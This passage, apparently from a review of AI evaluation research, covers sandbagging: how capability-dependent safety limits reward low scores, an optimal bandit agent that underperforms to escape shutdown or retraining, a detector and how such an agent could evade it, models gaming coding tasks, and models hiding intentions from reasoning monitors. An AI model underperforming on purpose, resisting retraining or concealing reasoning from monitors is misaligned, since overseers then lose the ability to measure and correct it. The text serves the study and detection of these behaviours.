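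If the model overspends by \$20, the best limit is \$80. That limit takes effect when the right amount is above \$60, and the right amount then averages \$80. In general, the best limit for a model that overspends by $b$ dollars is $100-b$, unless the model can't handle purchases that large.

Suppose the developer has one of two equally likely models and doesn't know which. A test can show how large a purchase the model can handle.

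| Case | Model | Largest purchase it can handle | Overspends by | Best limit if the developer knew the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capable model is less trustworthy | Weak | \$70 | \$0 | \$70 |
| | Capable | \$100 | \$40 | \$60 |
| The capable model is more trustworthy | Weak | \$70 | \$40 | \$60 |
| | Capable | \$100 | \$10 | \$90 |

In the first case, the developer wants to give the capable model the tighter limit, but that model can score low and get the \$70 limit meant for the weak one. The developer's best option is to set one limit of \$70 for both, which makes the test useless for this decision. In the second case, the capable model has no reason to score low and the weak model can't score high, so the developer does as well as if it had known from the start which model it had.

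Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in general, limits of this kind make honest performance the best choice only if they never get tighter as the score rises. Any model that prefers looser limits therefore has a reason to sandbag if safety rules restrict high scorers more tightly. If more capable models are also more biased, the best menu is a single limit for all scores.

### How an optimal agent underperforms

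In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) calculate what a perfectly strategic agent would do under a rule that penalises high scores. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. Here the agent takes a test of $T$ tasks, and each response gets a score for how dangerous it is. The agent is misaligned, so these scores are also its rewards. If its total reaches a threshold $h^*$, the evaluator shuts it down or retrains it, and it loses everything it gained. Otherwise it gets $T'$ further steps without supervision.

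Let $\mu$ be the average reward of the agent's favourite action, which is also the most dangerous one. At any point in the test, the agent's expected reward is what it expects to gain during the rest of the test plus

$$P_{\text{surv}}\times T'\mu,$$

where $P_{\text{surv}}$ is its chance of staying below the threshold. Suppose its total is now $h$, close to the threshold. Let $\beta$ be the least by which the safest action improves its chance of survival over any other action, and $\varepsilon$ the most that another action could add to its expected gains during the test. The agent then chooses the safest action if

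$$\beta\,(h+T'\mu)\ge\varepsilon.$$

The longer the agent expects to act freely afterwards, the more it will sacrifice during the test. In the paper's simulations, one use of the agent's favourite action was worth $\mu = 78.4$. With 100 free steps to come, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least that much.

The simulated test had 50 tasks and five possible actions, and the weakest action scored 2.4 on average. Using the favourite action for every task would score about 3,920 points. With a threshold of 1,000, the optimal agent used it for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then switched to weaker actions. With a threshold of 200, it switched sooner and used the weakest action more.

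### A test based on the agent's strategy

Dyer and colleagues use this predicted behaviour to build a detector. They calculate the probability of a sequence of scores if the agent is sandbagging optimally, and if it is honestly weak and always uses the weakest action. They base the verdict on the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, the favourite action scores 90 three quarters of the time and the weakest action only 1% of the time. If a sandbagger would use its favourite action on the first task, a first score of 90 is 75 times as likely from a sandbagger as from a weak agent.

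In 10,000 simulated tests for each kind of agent, the detector was almost perfect with a threshold of 500, even when the promised period of freedom was $10^{200}$ steps. With a threshold of 200, it got worse as that period grew. With a threshold of 100, it was almost useless once the agent could expect 100 free steps.

A lenient threshold lets the sandbagger reveal itself through high scores without reaching the threshold. Suppose it has 110 points with four tasks left and a threshold of 500. Four scores of 90 would bring its total only to 470, so it can use its favourite action with no risk of reaching 500. A weak agent would almost never finish with four such scores. A threshold of 100 rarely allows the sandbagger this many high scores. That threshold also stops honestly weak agents in about 55% of tests, because their occasional high scores add up, so it would be a poor release rule even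 if no agent sandbagged.

The detector works because the agent wants both high scores during the test and freedom afterwards. An agent that knew about the detector could use the weakest action throughout, and its scores would match a weak agent's. With a threshold of 500, it would lose fewer than 500 points this way and regain them within about seven steps after release. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that advanced agents may sandbag in more sophisticated ways to avoid detection. Their experiments used simulated bandits with known score distributions, not language models.

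One proposal is to keep the agent from learning how strict the test is, or how long it could act freely afterwards. This would be hard to combine with a menu of options that depends on the model believing the evaluators' promises. If evaluators conceal or understate the stakes in some tests, a model that learns of this has less reason to believe them in others.

### Whether present models respond to incentives

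All of these designs assume that the model compares outcomes and picks the best one. Current language models may not do this, or may do it only under some prompts. Bergemann and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that models make fairly coherent choices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models' choices between pairs of options fit a single ranking better than smaller models' choices did. But measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a menu that works under one prompt may fail under another.

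Bergemann and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restriction or unlearning. This shows that a stated incentive can change a score, but not that a model would weigh both a 20% chance of an audit and its consequences. The o3 case described earlier is too ambiguous to settle whether it would. Models also overestimate their own success rates, so a penalty for overstating would often punish honest mistakes.

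Incentives can shape a model's behaviour even if the model has no foresight. If a developer repeatedly retrains versions that score high on dangerous tasks and keeps those that score low, versions that hide their ability will survive. Bergemann and colleagues call this the evolutionary channel, and they cite a 2026 study by Singh and colleagues in which models often gamed coding tasks without writing down any plan to deceive. An evaluator can't fix this by describing a better menu in the prompt, because these models respond to what the developer actually rewarded or removed.

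### Training for honesty instead

Mechanism design takes a model's goals as given and changes its situation. A developer could instead try to train a model that answers honestly even when it has nothing to gain from honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can guarantee such honesty about latent facts, which are facts the developer can't observe.

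Their definition of honesty concerns the model's beliefs. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if the model considers no other value more probable:

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y=y\mid\text{observations})\ge P_{\text{model}}(Y=\hat y\mid\text{observations})\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

An answer is truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful. If developers could always recognise correct answers, rewarding those answers would also encourage honesty, because a model would have the best chance of a reward if it gave its best guess.

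Rewarding honesty is difficult because developers can reward only answers they believe to be correct. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether programs contain bugs, and labels every training example correctly. A model that reports its own belief gets full marks. So does a model that predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Later, both models are given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model reports the bug, and the simulator calls the program correct. Both had earned the same marks on every training example, so the feedback did not favor either one.

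Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training that aims for a robustly capable model, one that does as well as possible on its objective even when conditions change:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds if the training method has no preference among models that are equally capable in training.

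Under the second result, such training may well produce an honest model, but the developer can't be certain that it has. Both results assume that the model and the developer represent the world with the same variables. In practice they may not, which would make honesty harder even to define.

Sandbagging can cause the kind of mistake the first result describes. If a model denies an ability and then fails the test on purpose, an evaluator who trusts the test will reward the denial as correct. Training for honesty would then teach the model to keep denying the ability.

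Some training methods fall outside the theorems, such as any that favour honest models over equally capable simulators for reasons other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to give feedback on what the model believes. Developers can also use better instruments to observe some hidden facts, as astronomers did when they used a telescope to confirm the predicted planet Neptune. However, developers are unlikely to manage this for every fact they care about.

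Training a model with feedback on its internal states might teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) showing that this can happen when a model is trained against a monitor that reads its written reasoning. An evaluator would therefore want to keep at least one monitor of internal states out of training and use it only for testing.
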